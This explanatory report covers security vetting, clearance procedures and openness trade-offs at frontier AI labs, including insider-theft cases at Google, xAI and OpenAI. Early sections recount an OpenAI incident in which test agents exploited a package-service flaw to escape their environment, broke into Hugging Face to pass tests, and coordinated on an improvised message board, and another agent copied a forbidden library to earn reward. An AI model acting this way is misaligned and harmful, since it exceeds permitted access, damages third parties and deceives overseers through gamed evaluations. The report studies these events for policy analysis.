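# Security vetting and openness in AI labs and AI safety organizations

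## What AI labs keep secret, and what openness means

Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct before and during access to something sensitive. Governments vet the people who handle classified information, and a security clearance is a government's formal decision to trust someone with such information up to a given level. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now hold secrets that foreign states and commercial rivals want, so they face the question of whether to screen their staff similarly. The answer depends a good deal on the secret, because some of what these companies know would be dangerous if stolen, while some of it concerns dangers of their own products that other people need to know about.

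The companies are called frontier developers, or labs. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve that had published a policy on severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The larger labs have safety teams that study how models misbehave and how to prevent it. METR is an outside evaluator, an independent nonprofit that tests developers' models or investigates their incidents. Redwood Research is a safety nonprofit that sometimes works with METR. Governments also have testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

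A single internal report can raise most of the difficulties of deciding what a lab should keep secret. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment without direct internet access. According to the technical report that OpenAI published the following month, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of material that would help them pass the test. A full internal report on such an event would contain information about the model's weights, unpublished training methods, how the model misbehaved, and what the company's staff did.

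### Four kinds of information

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The incident report would not print the weights, but it would record where the copies are stored and who has access to them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the policy research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief with the weights can run the model at once, without doing any research. Here the thief would get a model that had just broken into a company. The theft would harm the next company the model attacked, as well as OpenAI. Keeping weights private harms fewer people, mainly researchers and defenders who want a strong model under their own control. Hugging Face's security team, for example, had begun containing the intrusion with its own open-source models before OpenAI got in touch,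 as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement. Eleven of the twelve developer policies that METR compared include measures to protect weights.

The nine common elements in that comparison do not include protecting algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models. These secrets are harder to guard than model weights. Weights are a file that a company can lock up in one place, while a method exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Some of the most important methods are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their evidence on leak routes comes from the judgment of 20 experts in a workshop and interviews, not from a count of known thefts.

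A rival that steals a training method gets no working model, but it can improve every model it trains from then on if it has the computers, data and engineers to use the method. The RAND report gives the example of a rival obtaining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, before it was published. The gains can be large, since better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The developer loses its lead if a method leaks, and its country may lose one too, but secrecy harms other scientists and anyone who would have benefited from their work. The RAND report calls it "highly contested" whether sharing such methods widely does more good than harm, and it declines to settle the question. Theft also explains only part of how rivals catch up. Helen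 Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, warned the US Senate that AI companies are vulnerable to insiders, people with authorized access who could leak, steal or sabotage. But Toner (2026) also called it a mistake to assume that Chinese advances rest on theft alone.

Safety findings are what a developer learns about how its models misbehave and why its safeguards fail. OpenAI published many after the incident. In one training task, staff had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded, which reinforced the behavior. In the cybersecurity test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Other developers can use this finding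 by checking their own tests for impossible tasks. If such findings stay hidden, other developers repeat the mistake, and third parties like Hugging Face are harmed. A leak mostly embarrasses the developer, unless the finding contains a usable attack, such as an unfixed software flaw.

The last kind is knowledge of the company's own conduct: what its people knew, when they knew it, and whether they followed the law and their own rules. By OpenAI's account, around May 26 an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. The company applied fixes and resumed the tests on July 7, and within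 days agents were inside Hugging Face. Journalists treated this chronology as the news, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A foreign intelligence service gains almost nothing from learning that an on-call engineer let a test continue. A leak hurts the company and the staff who made the decision, while secrecy harms everyone who has to judge how far to trust the company, including its board, its regulators and Hugging Face.

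### Four kinds of openness

People who call a lab "open" or "closed" can mean quite different things, because the audience differs.

A lab's own staff are the narrowest audience for its information. When staff discuss their work freely, a researcher on one team can recognize another team's odd result as a warning. In early July, OpenAI's leaders for incident response either did not know that the agents had built a message board or did not see why it mattered, although one team had seen such a board in May and responders had identified one in June. OpenAI does not blame secrecy for this, and by most accounts its staff could see a great deal. Still, the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it, and stricter compartmentalization, which divides a project so that each group knows only its own part, would hardly have helped. Yet compartmentalization is the central principle that Brass-Gershovich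 and colleagues recommend for protecting methods.

OpenAI's name once stood for publishing research for everyone to use. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit, it wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Weeks later, research director Ilya Sutskever privately told Elon Musk and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. His email of January 2, 2016, which UPI (2024) reported after the company released it, said it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term. Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI. The company stayed open in practice for a while, and when it had 60 staff it still described itself as publishing at the top conferences and giving away software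 tools. By March 2023, before national security had become a reason to keep methods secret, it was withholding most technical details of its GPT-4 model. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition and that safety was likely to matter more later.

The company still published some of its research. In *Hello World*, the first post on a blog about alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended), OpenAI's researchers promised to share safety work that was too early or too narrow for a full paper. A lab can thus publish less of one kind of information and more of another. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued after the incident that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue has a commercial interest in openness because his business is built on shared models, but his company had also just spent days investigating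 an attack without knowing whose agents were behind it.

Access for outside evaluators lies between the two: a few people see far more than the public does and report on it. After the incident, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, largely with the help of AI tools. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

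Unlike all of these, disclosure of wrongdoing does not require the company's agreement. An employee tells a board, a regulator, a court or a newspaper that the company has broken the law or its own promises. This usually requires little technical detail. Such disclosure can be hard to distinguish from ordinary work with evaluators. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it called mishandling of sensitive information. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR.

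### Vetting and the other controls

A company can protect information in several ways, which arguments about "clearances" for AI researchers often fail to distinguish. Vetting is how the company decides whom to trust. Access control limits what a trusted person can reach, usually on the principle of need to know, which means people see only what their job requires. Monitoring tracks what people and programs do with their access. Confidentiality duties, usually in a contract, limit what someone may say.

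Background checks and access controls can fail separately. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes an access problem reported by former staff and others familiar with the company. They said most of OpenAI's code was in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the weights are not in the shared one. Background checks would not have prevented the access problem, because a vetted engineer would have had the same view of the code as an unvetted one. Access controls also do not show which employees can be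 trusted. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in a conference room.

The monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on June 27, but monitoring failed because people judged that the activity did not call for stopping the test. Watching employees has the same weakness, since somebody has to read the alert correctly and act on it.

The terms of METR's visit mostly restricted what the three investigators could access and disclose, and would have restricted a loyal visitor as much as a spy. The investigators could read transcripts and ask for more data, but could not query the main model involved or pull records from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, except the broad scope and terms of the work.

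Strict security regimes combine all of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for methods, and at the highest two they expect government-standard vetting, isolated facilities, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A person can support some of these measures without supporting the rest.

### One report under the wrong rule

It makes sense to let almost nobody access a model's weights. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and cut off its own researchers' access to it. Restricting the whole incident report in the same way would do damage. Teams preparing the next training run would not learn that the last one had rewarded prying into forbidden systems, and JFrog, the firm that makes Artifactory, would not learn that its product needed fixing.

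Most of the safety findings are suitable for publication, but the training recipe is not, and neither are the software flaws until they are fixed. OpenAI privately reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog on July 6, more than two weeks before saying anything publicly. An attacker who read about the flaw before it was fixed could have used it against JFrog's other customers.

It seems reasonable to let a company redact what it regards as its algorithmic secrets. In the published investigation, METR marks where OpenAI removed quantities, some context on how the main model was trained, and part of one agent's name. METR also states that, apart from the omissions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, which suggests that outsiders can report on misbehavior without revealing algorithmic secrets. A company should not have the same right over information about its conduct,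 because it could remove evidence against itself. In this case the agreed scope had a similar effect, since it excluded both the earlier episodes in May and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings, which was fairly candid, though OpenAI could have chosen to disclose less.

An employee who believes managers ignored a warning has good reason to give a regulator the timeline of events without asking permission. But a rule that protected disclosing the entire incident report would also protect disclosing where the model weights are stored and how the model was trained, which a regulator investigating a missed alert doesn't need to know.

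Some passages contain both a safety finding and an algorithmic secret, so sorting a document page by page can't separate them. Why the agents learned to probe systems they had no business accessing is a safety finding, but the explanation lies partly in how OpenAI trained the model to persist at hard tasks and work with other agents, which is an algorithmic secret. OpenAI published a chart of how often the model did this "over some part of training" but left the training itself vague. A researcher at another lab can see from the chart that the behavior grew, but would find it much harder to tell whether their own lab's training is similar enough to produce the same thing.

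## How a security clearance works, and what AI labs do now

RAND's researchers expect government-standard vetting at their two highest levels of protection. In the United States, that means a security clearance, which no company can issue. Government officials investigate the person and decide whether to grant the clearance, while the employer does most of the daily work of controlling what that person can access. AI labs have copied much of the employer's work, but they have no real substitute for the government's investigation and decision.

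### From sponsorship to access

Under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule for contractors, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for approval to do classified work. The company must exist under US law, be free of heavy foreign influence, and have people with clearances in charge of its security and of a program to detect insider threats. It can then request clearances for employees who need classified information to do their part of a contract, but it may not use these requests to build up "a cache of cleared employees". Employees cannot apply for clearances themselves.

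The engineer fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. The company's security officer checks that the form is complete, but may not share the answers inside the company or use them for anything else. A simpler form is slowly replacing the SF-86. The government collected a little over 300 of the new forms in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform.

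The next step is the investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. Investigators search records, using automated searches where they can, and interview people about possible concerns when the case requires it. A Top Secret clearance requires a deeper investigation than a Secret one, and some agencies add a polygraph test.

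In adjudication, an official weighs the findings and grants or refuses the clearance. The criteria are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), usually known as SEAD 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may mitigate the concern.

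Under SEAD 4, the adjudicator judges the whole person instead of using a points system. He considers, among other things, how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether someone could use it to pressure her. A single problem can be enough for a refusal. The adjudicator must also resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so an applicant can fail without anyone showing that she did something wrong.

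A favorable decision makes the engineer eligible for access, but before she can see anything, she must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the US government, not her employer. She must also have a need to know the particular information, so a Top Secret clearance gives her no right to browse Top Secret files.

Her obligations continue for as long as she has access. ODNI's *SEAD 3*, a companion directive, requires people with clearances to report unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts, as Jones (2017) told Defense Logistics Agency staff in *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities*. The directive also covers money and living arrangements. *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a guide from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, lists an unusual gain of $10,000, a debt 120 days overdue, and a roommate who is a foreign national and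 stays 30 days. "Foreign national" here means anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so a colleague with a green card counts. That definition would matter a lot at an AI lab, where many people's close friends are colleagues from abroad. The contractor must also tell the government about adverse information on its cleared staff, though not rumors, and about suspicious approaches to them.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. At the end of June 2026, DCSA ended those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in favor of continuous vetting, which runs repeated automated checks on people who already have access. When a check turns up something, officials receive an alert and decide whether to investigate. The number of alerts waiting for an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted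 Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

### How long it takes, and who can get one

At a 2026 meeting with contractors, DCSA officials gave the average number of days for a first clearance in industry, which ClearanceJobs, a job board and news site for people with clearances, reported:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
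| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so more investigators alone would not fix the delay. It is hard to tell whether the wait is getting longer, because these averages cover all cases, while older figures usually left out the slowest tenth. The older figures were also often wrong. GAO checked 305 official clearance statistics from 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Much of what Congress and the public heard from 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took.

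Many people start work before their vetting is finished. The government can give a contractor's employee temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has come up. The council estimates that about 80% of people vetted across the federal workforce do not have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data.

ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) reports that the last government-wide count, for 2019, found 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information, 1.3 million of them at Top Secret. Newer official figures from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, leave out four of its intelligence agencies. According to ClearanceJobs, they show about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, of whom between 2.2 and 2.4 million actually had access. The others include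 people who have left cleared jobs but remain eligible. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* counts more than a million cleared contractor employees at 12,000 facilities. The research staff of the frontier labs would add little to these numbers. An eight-month wait for each new hire would probably be a bigger problem for a lab than the system's overall capacity.

Citizenship is a firmer barrier. The contractor rule reserves clearances for US citizens, with one exception called a Limited Access Authorization. The government may grant it in rare cases where a foreigner has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. It never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to the person's country. That last condition leaves a Chinese citizen with access to very little.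 Many AI researchers at US labs are foreign citizens, so a lab that required clearances for its main research would lose those researchers unless Congress or the executive branch changed the rule.

Britain has a similar system of levels. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard covers identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record, and is not formally a clearance. The levels above it are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting for frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. Applicants do not always have to be British citizens, but they usually need to have lived in the country for several years.

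### Losing a clearance

When the government suspends or revokes an employee's eligibility, it notifies the contractor, which has no say in the decision and must immediately cut off the employee's access to classified information. The employee receives a Statement of Reasons listing the government's concerns and can contest it before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. One such case (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2006) involved a man who, among other things, had opened an inappropriate email at work and caused problems with his colleagues' computers. He received his Statement of Reasons in August 2005 and won his clearance in January 2006.

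The courts offer much less. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a naval submarine facility in Washington State when the Navy denied him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures but could not review the substance of its decision. A lower court had relied on a general presumption that people can appeal against government decisions, but the justices wrote that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security" (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*).

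The reach of *Egan* is disputed. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argued that officials and scholars often cite the case for sweeping presidential powers, though it was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute. Still, SEAD 4 itself creates no right to judicial review, and judges will rarely consider a person's claim that an adjudicator misjudged her character. This matters if an agency revokes a clearance to punish a critic.

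### A researcher goes through the guidelines

A fictional case shows how the guidelines work. Dr. Lin came to California from China for her doctorate and became a US citizen in 2019. Her employer, an AI lab, wins a contract to test models on classified networks and requests a Top Secret clearance for her. Her retired parents live in Nanjing, and she calls them every week. She last used cannabis three months before filling in the SF-86. She owns $8 million of her employer's stock and $300,000 of stock in a Chinese technology company.

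Dr. Lin's parents come under the guideline on foreign influence. The adjudicator asks whether the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, and considers whether the country is known to target Americans for secrets, as China is. Having relatives abroad does not automatically disqualify anyone. One mitigating condition is that contact is casual and infrequent, which does not fit weekly calls to one's parents. She has a better chance of showing that her ties to the United States are so deep and longstanding that she would resolve any conflict in its favor. Her husband, house and fifteen years in California would help, as would the fact that her parents are retired teachers. It would hurt if her father had worked for a military research institute. But she cannot eliminate the risk, because she does not control where her parents live or who visits them.

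She has more control over her cannabis use. California law permits it, but SEAD 4 uses the federal definition of a controlled substance, and a federal statute bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses such drugs unlawfully. Her last use, three months ago, is too recent for her to argue that it happened long ago. She can stop, avoid the people and places she associates with cannabis, and sign a statement that she will never use drugs again and that any future use is grounds for revocation. The guidelines set no waiting period, so an adjudicator might find three months of abstinence too short and a year sufficient. Using cannabis again after getting access would be a separate and more serious problem.

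She could make things much worse by leaving the cannabis off the form. Deliberately omitting it would raise a concern about dishonesty under the personal conduct guideline. Correcting the form can mitigate that concern, but only if she does so promptly and before an investigator confronts her.

The financial guideline is mainly about debts, unpaid taxes and unexplained money, not wealth itself. Someone who needs money may sell secrets, and someone with unexplained money may already have done so. Dr. Lin can show her stock grants and tax returns, which should settle any concern about her employer's shares. Her Chinese shares fall under the foreign influence guideline. They make up less than 4% of her holdings, so she could argue that they are too small to sway her, or she could sell them.

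Dr. Lin's $8 million would shrink if news of a serious safety failure at her lab came out, so she has a reason to keep quiet about the company's conduct. An outside evaluator might worry about this conflict of interest most, but the financial guideline does not cover it. The conflict gives a foreign government no obvious way to pressure her.

On these facts, an adjudicator could reasonably decide either way. Her recent drug use would probably rule out temporary eligibility, so she would have to wait for the full decision. If she had kept her Chinese citizenship, the lab could not have obtained a Top Secret clearance for her.

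### What an employer can do alone

Without a classified contract, the lab could not get Dr. Lin a clearance. The secrets it wants to protect, such as model weights and training methods, belong to the company and are not classified. Even with a contract, her clearance would cover only the government's information, and the lab could not use her SF-86 answers to decide whether to give her access to the weights.

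The lab also cannot order a government investigation for its own purposes. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* restrict the work to authorized investigative providers, which act for government agencies. A private employer can confirm a candidate's identity, degrees and past jobs, call references, search public court records, and read the candidate's online posts. It has no general right to search FBI, tax or intelligence files. If an intelligence service knows that one of the candidate's references works for a foreign government, the lab will not find out unless somebody tells it. Federal law forbids most private employers from giving job applicants lie detector tests.

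California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, adds a further constraint. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. An employer that wants an outside firm to report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and obtain written authorization. The candidate may then request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

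Lyons has a point about candidates who are agents, since the report would show them which contacts investigators had noticed. For everyone else, the copy may be the only chance to correct a mistake, such as confusion with another person of the same name, because a private employer does not have to offer a hearing. The act's requirements for these reports apply when an outside firm investigates. That may be one reason for a lab to employ its own investigators, although other California privacy and employment rules still apply to them.

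The government could fill part of the gap. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and it listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. Just Security's contributors suggest that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. That would avoid Lyons's problem, but candidates would be judged on evidence they couldn't see.

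### What the labs do now

The fullest account of current practice is a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of that investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access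 controls and insider-risk monitoring.

Anthropic also told investors, in a filing before its stock market listing, that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more to try. A lab can do a fair amount about this threat by itself, with careful identity checks and in-person interviews. The filing also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which no check at hiring can rule out.

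Job advertisements suggest that insider-risk work has grown quickly. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites counts of insider-risk postings compiled by the employment data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic had 9 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026, while OpenAI had 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. These numbers are small, and not every posting leads to a hire. The change in OpenAI's requirements may be more telling. In early 2024 it was looking for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. By late 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for a base salary of up to $500,000.

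A lab that hires such people gets investigators whom the government has already vetted and who know how agencies run these programs. Their clearances do not cover the colleagues they investigate.

Much of what the labs have built resembles the work that 32 CFR Part 117 assigns to a contractor. The closed building and the tented spaces enforce need to know physically. The internal-risk teams resemble the insider threat program that every cleared contractor must run. Investigators at both companies search security logs for signs of data leaving or unusual behavior, and Anthropic's also conduct sensitive interviews with staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, recommends similar measures in its *Issue Brief* on security: minimal access for each user, two or more administrators for critical operations, and tools to spot abnormal behavior. The brief's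 list of measures against insiders does not include background investigations. Access controls seem uneven in practice, if former staff are right about OpenAI's shared code repository.

The labs mostly lack the parts of vetting that the government does. Their monitoring can detect an employee copying an unusual number of files, but it would not normally reveal an arrest or missed debt payments, which government record checks are meant to catch. Michael Evanoff, a former assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at the company Verkada, recommends that firms with national security work check employees' finances regularly after hiring them. There is no public evidence that the labs do this across their research staff. Researchers also cannot transfer one lab's approval to another, whereas an agency within the Department of War takes about two days to accept someone whom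 another agency has already vetted.

The labs' decisions are also harder to examine than the government's. An applicant for a clearance can read in SEAD 4 beforehand that recent drug use counts against her and what she can do about it. Anthropic described its vetting to the Financial Times as strict, but in Constantin's account it did not explain what would disqualify a candidate or who decides. A contractor's employee who loses her clearance receives a written Statement of Reasons and can ask for a hearing from people who do not work for her employer. When a lab rejects a candidate as a security risk, the lab is both an interested party and the judge. California law lets the candidate request a copy of an outside firm's report on her, and that may be the closest she gets to a Statement of Reasons.

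## How insiders take secrets, and how well screening finds them

People who want AI labs to vet staff as governments do usually argue from leakage. Their argument has four premises:

1. Insiders are a serious route by which secrets leave a lab.
2. The loss would do great harm.
3. Screening picks out the people who would cause it.
4. Screening adds something that access controls do not.

The argument depends on all of them. A lab could have several spies on its staff and still gain nothing from vetting if vetting can't distinguish them from other employees.

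Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and influential case for tighter security at AI labs in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dismissed him. He expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and he thought researchers were already developing the methods for it in offices no more secure than an ordinary startup's. By his account, thousands of employees could see the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak from the labs to China within 12 to 24 months. His proposed remedies included security clearances, regular tests of employees' integrity, constant monitoring, and much less freedom to leave.

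The essay's 24-month window ended in June 2026, and no public evidence settles whether the leak happened. Its picture of labs that barely check anyone is out of date, because labs have since hired intelligence veterans and insider-risk teams. But the harm is easier to believe in now that a lab's own agents have broken into another company. Officials have also adopted Aschenbrenner's language. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called "winning the global super intelligence race" a national security matter ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). There are also several cases to test the argument on now, whereas in 2024 Aschenbrenner had only one good one, an engineer at Google.

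### Three cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the machines in its AI data centers. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence recounted in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Meanwhile Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He then founded his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

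The indictment that the US Department of Justice unsealed in March 2024 says Ding pasted text from Google's source files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023. Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google searched his history and found the earlier uploads only after it learned, a few weeks later, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a startup. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

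A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. In August, a judge overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and held that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

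A clearance requirement would have excluded Ding, because a Chinese citizen cannot get an ordinary clearance, but it would also have excluded every harmless Chinese engineer at Google. An individual assessment in 2019 would probably have found little, since his dealings with the Chinese firms began three years later. The duties that continue after clearance look more promising. Ding would have had to report his outside job and his long stays in China, or hide them from a government that records who enters and leaves the United States.

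The case of Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, involves no foreign state. xAI sued him in August 2025. According to its complaint, Li had helped train the company's Grok models, sold about $7 million of its stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, and copied confidential files to his own storage a few days before resigning. He then allegedly renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said the material could save a competitor billions of dollars in research. The company says it found the copying when it reviewed security logs two weeks after he left, and that Li later admitted, in a meeting with his lawyer present, that he had taken files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Much of this account comes from xAI, and taking the files would not prove that Li used them at OpenAI.

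A clearance check would almost certainly have missed this. The financial guideline covers debt and unexplained money, but Li had sold shares he legitimately owned. Wanting to work for a competitor is normal in the industry, and a job offer from another American company is not a warning sign under any of the government's thirteen guidelines. Li was caught through security logs, though late.

In the third case, OpenAI staff found a small recording device in an executive conference room on September 30, 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television. The US Department of Justice says OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. Cameras had recorded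 him near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to enter it. Prosecutors allege that he went in on October 5 and looked behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that he left a bag in a different room the same day, and that security staff found another similar recorder there, next to his wallet.

Prosecutors have since alleged in a complaint that Alfozan asked an internal tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars, and used an AI tool for employees to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, relays the claim that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. Investigators say they found dozens of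 meeting recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). If so, finding the device within two days looks less impressive, because earlier recordings had gone unnoticed.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). It is unclear whether a government was behind the recorder. The Saudi consulate offered to cover his bail, whatever the amount, and prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for his family's flights home. But Judge Alex Tse said of the prosecutors' case, "There is no spy story that we're talking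 about right now," when he released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on November 24 (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that by December 3 prosecutors were asking the court to jail him again, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him a reason to flee.

Of the three cases, vetting would have had the best chance of flagging his. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to return for a job on a Saudi AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which describes the filing. Some of those messages may predate his hiring. The government's questionnaire asks about foreign contacts, and an honest answer would have led to close scrutiny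 under the foreign influence guideline. A dishonest answer might well have gone undetected, because background investigators do not read applicants' private messages. He had also worked at Meta, according to *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (Combs, 2026), so a former employer could have vouched for an ordinary career in the industry.

Foreign states recruit employees inside technology companies. US prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about the platform's users (US Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted in 2022, was a US citizen, so a citizenship requirement would not have excluded him.

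### How much the cases support the first two premises

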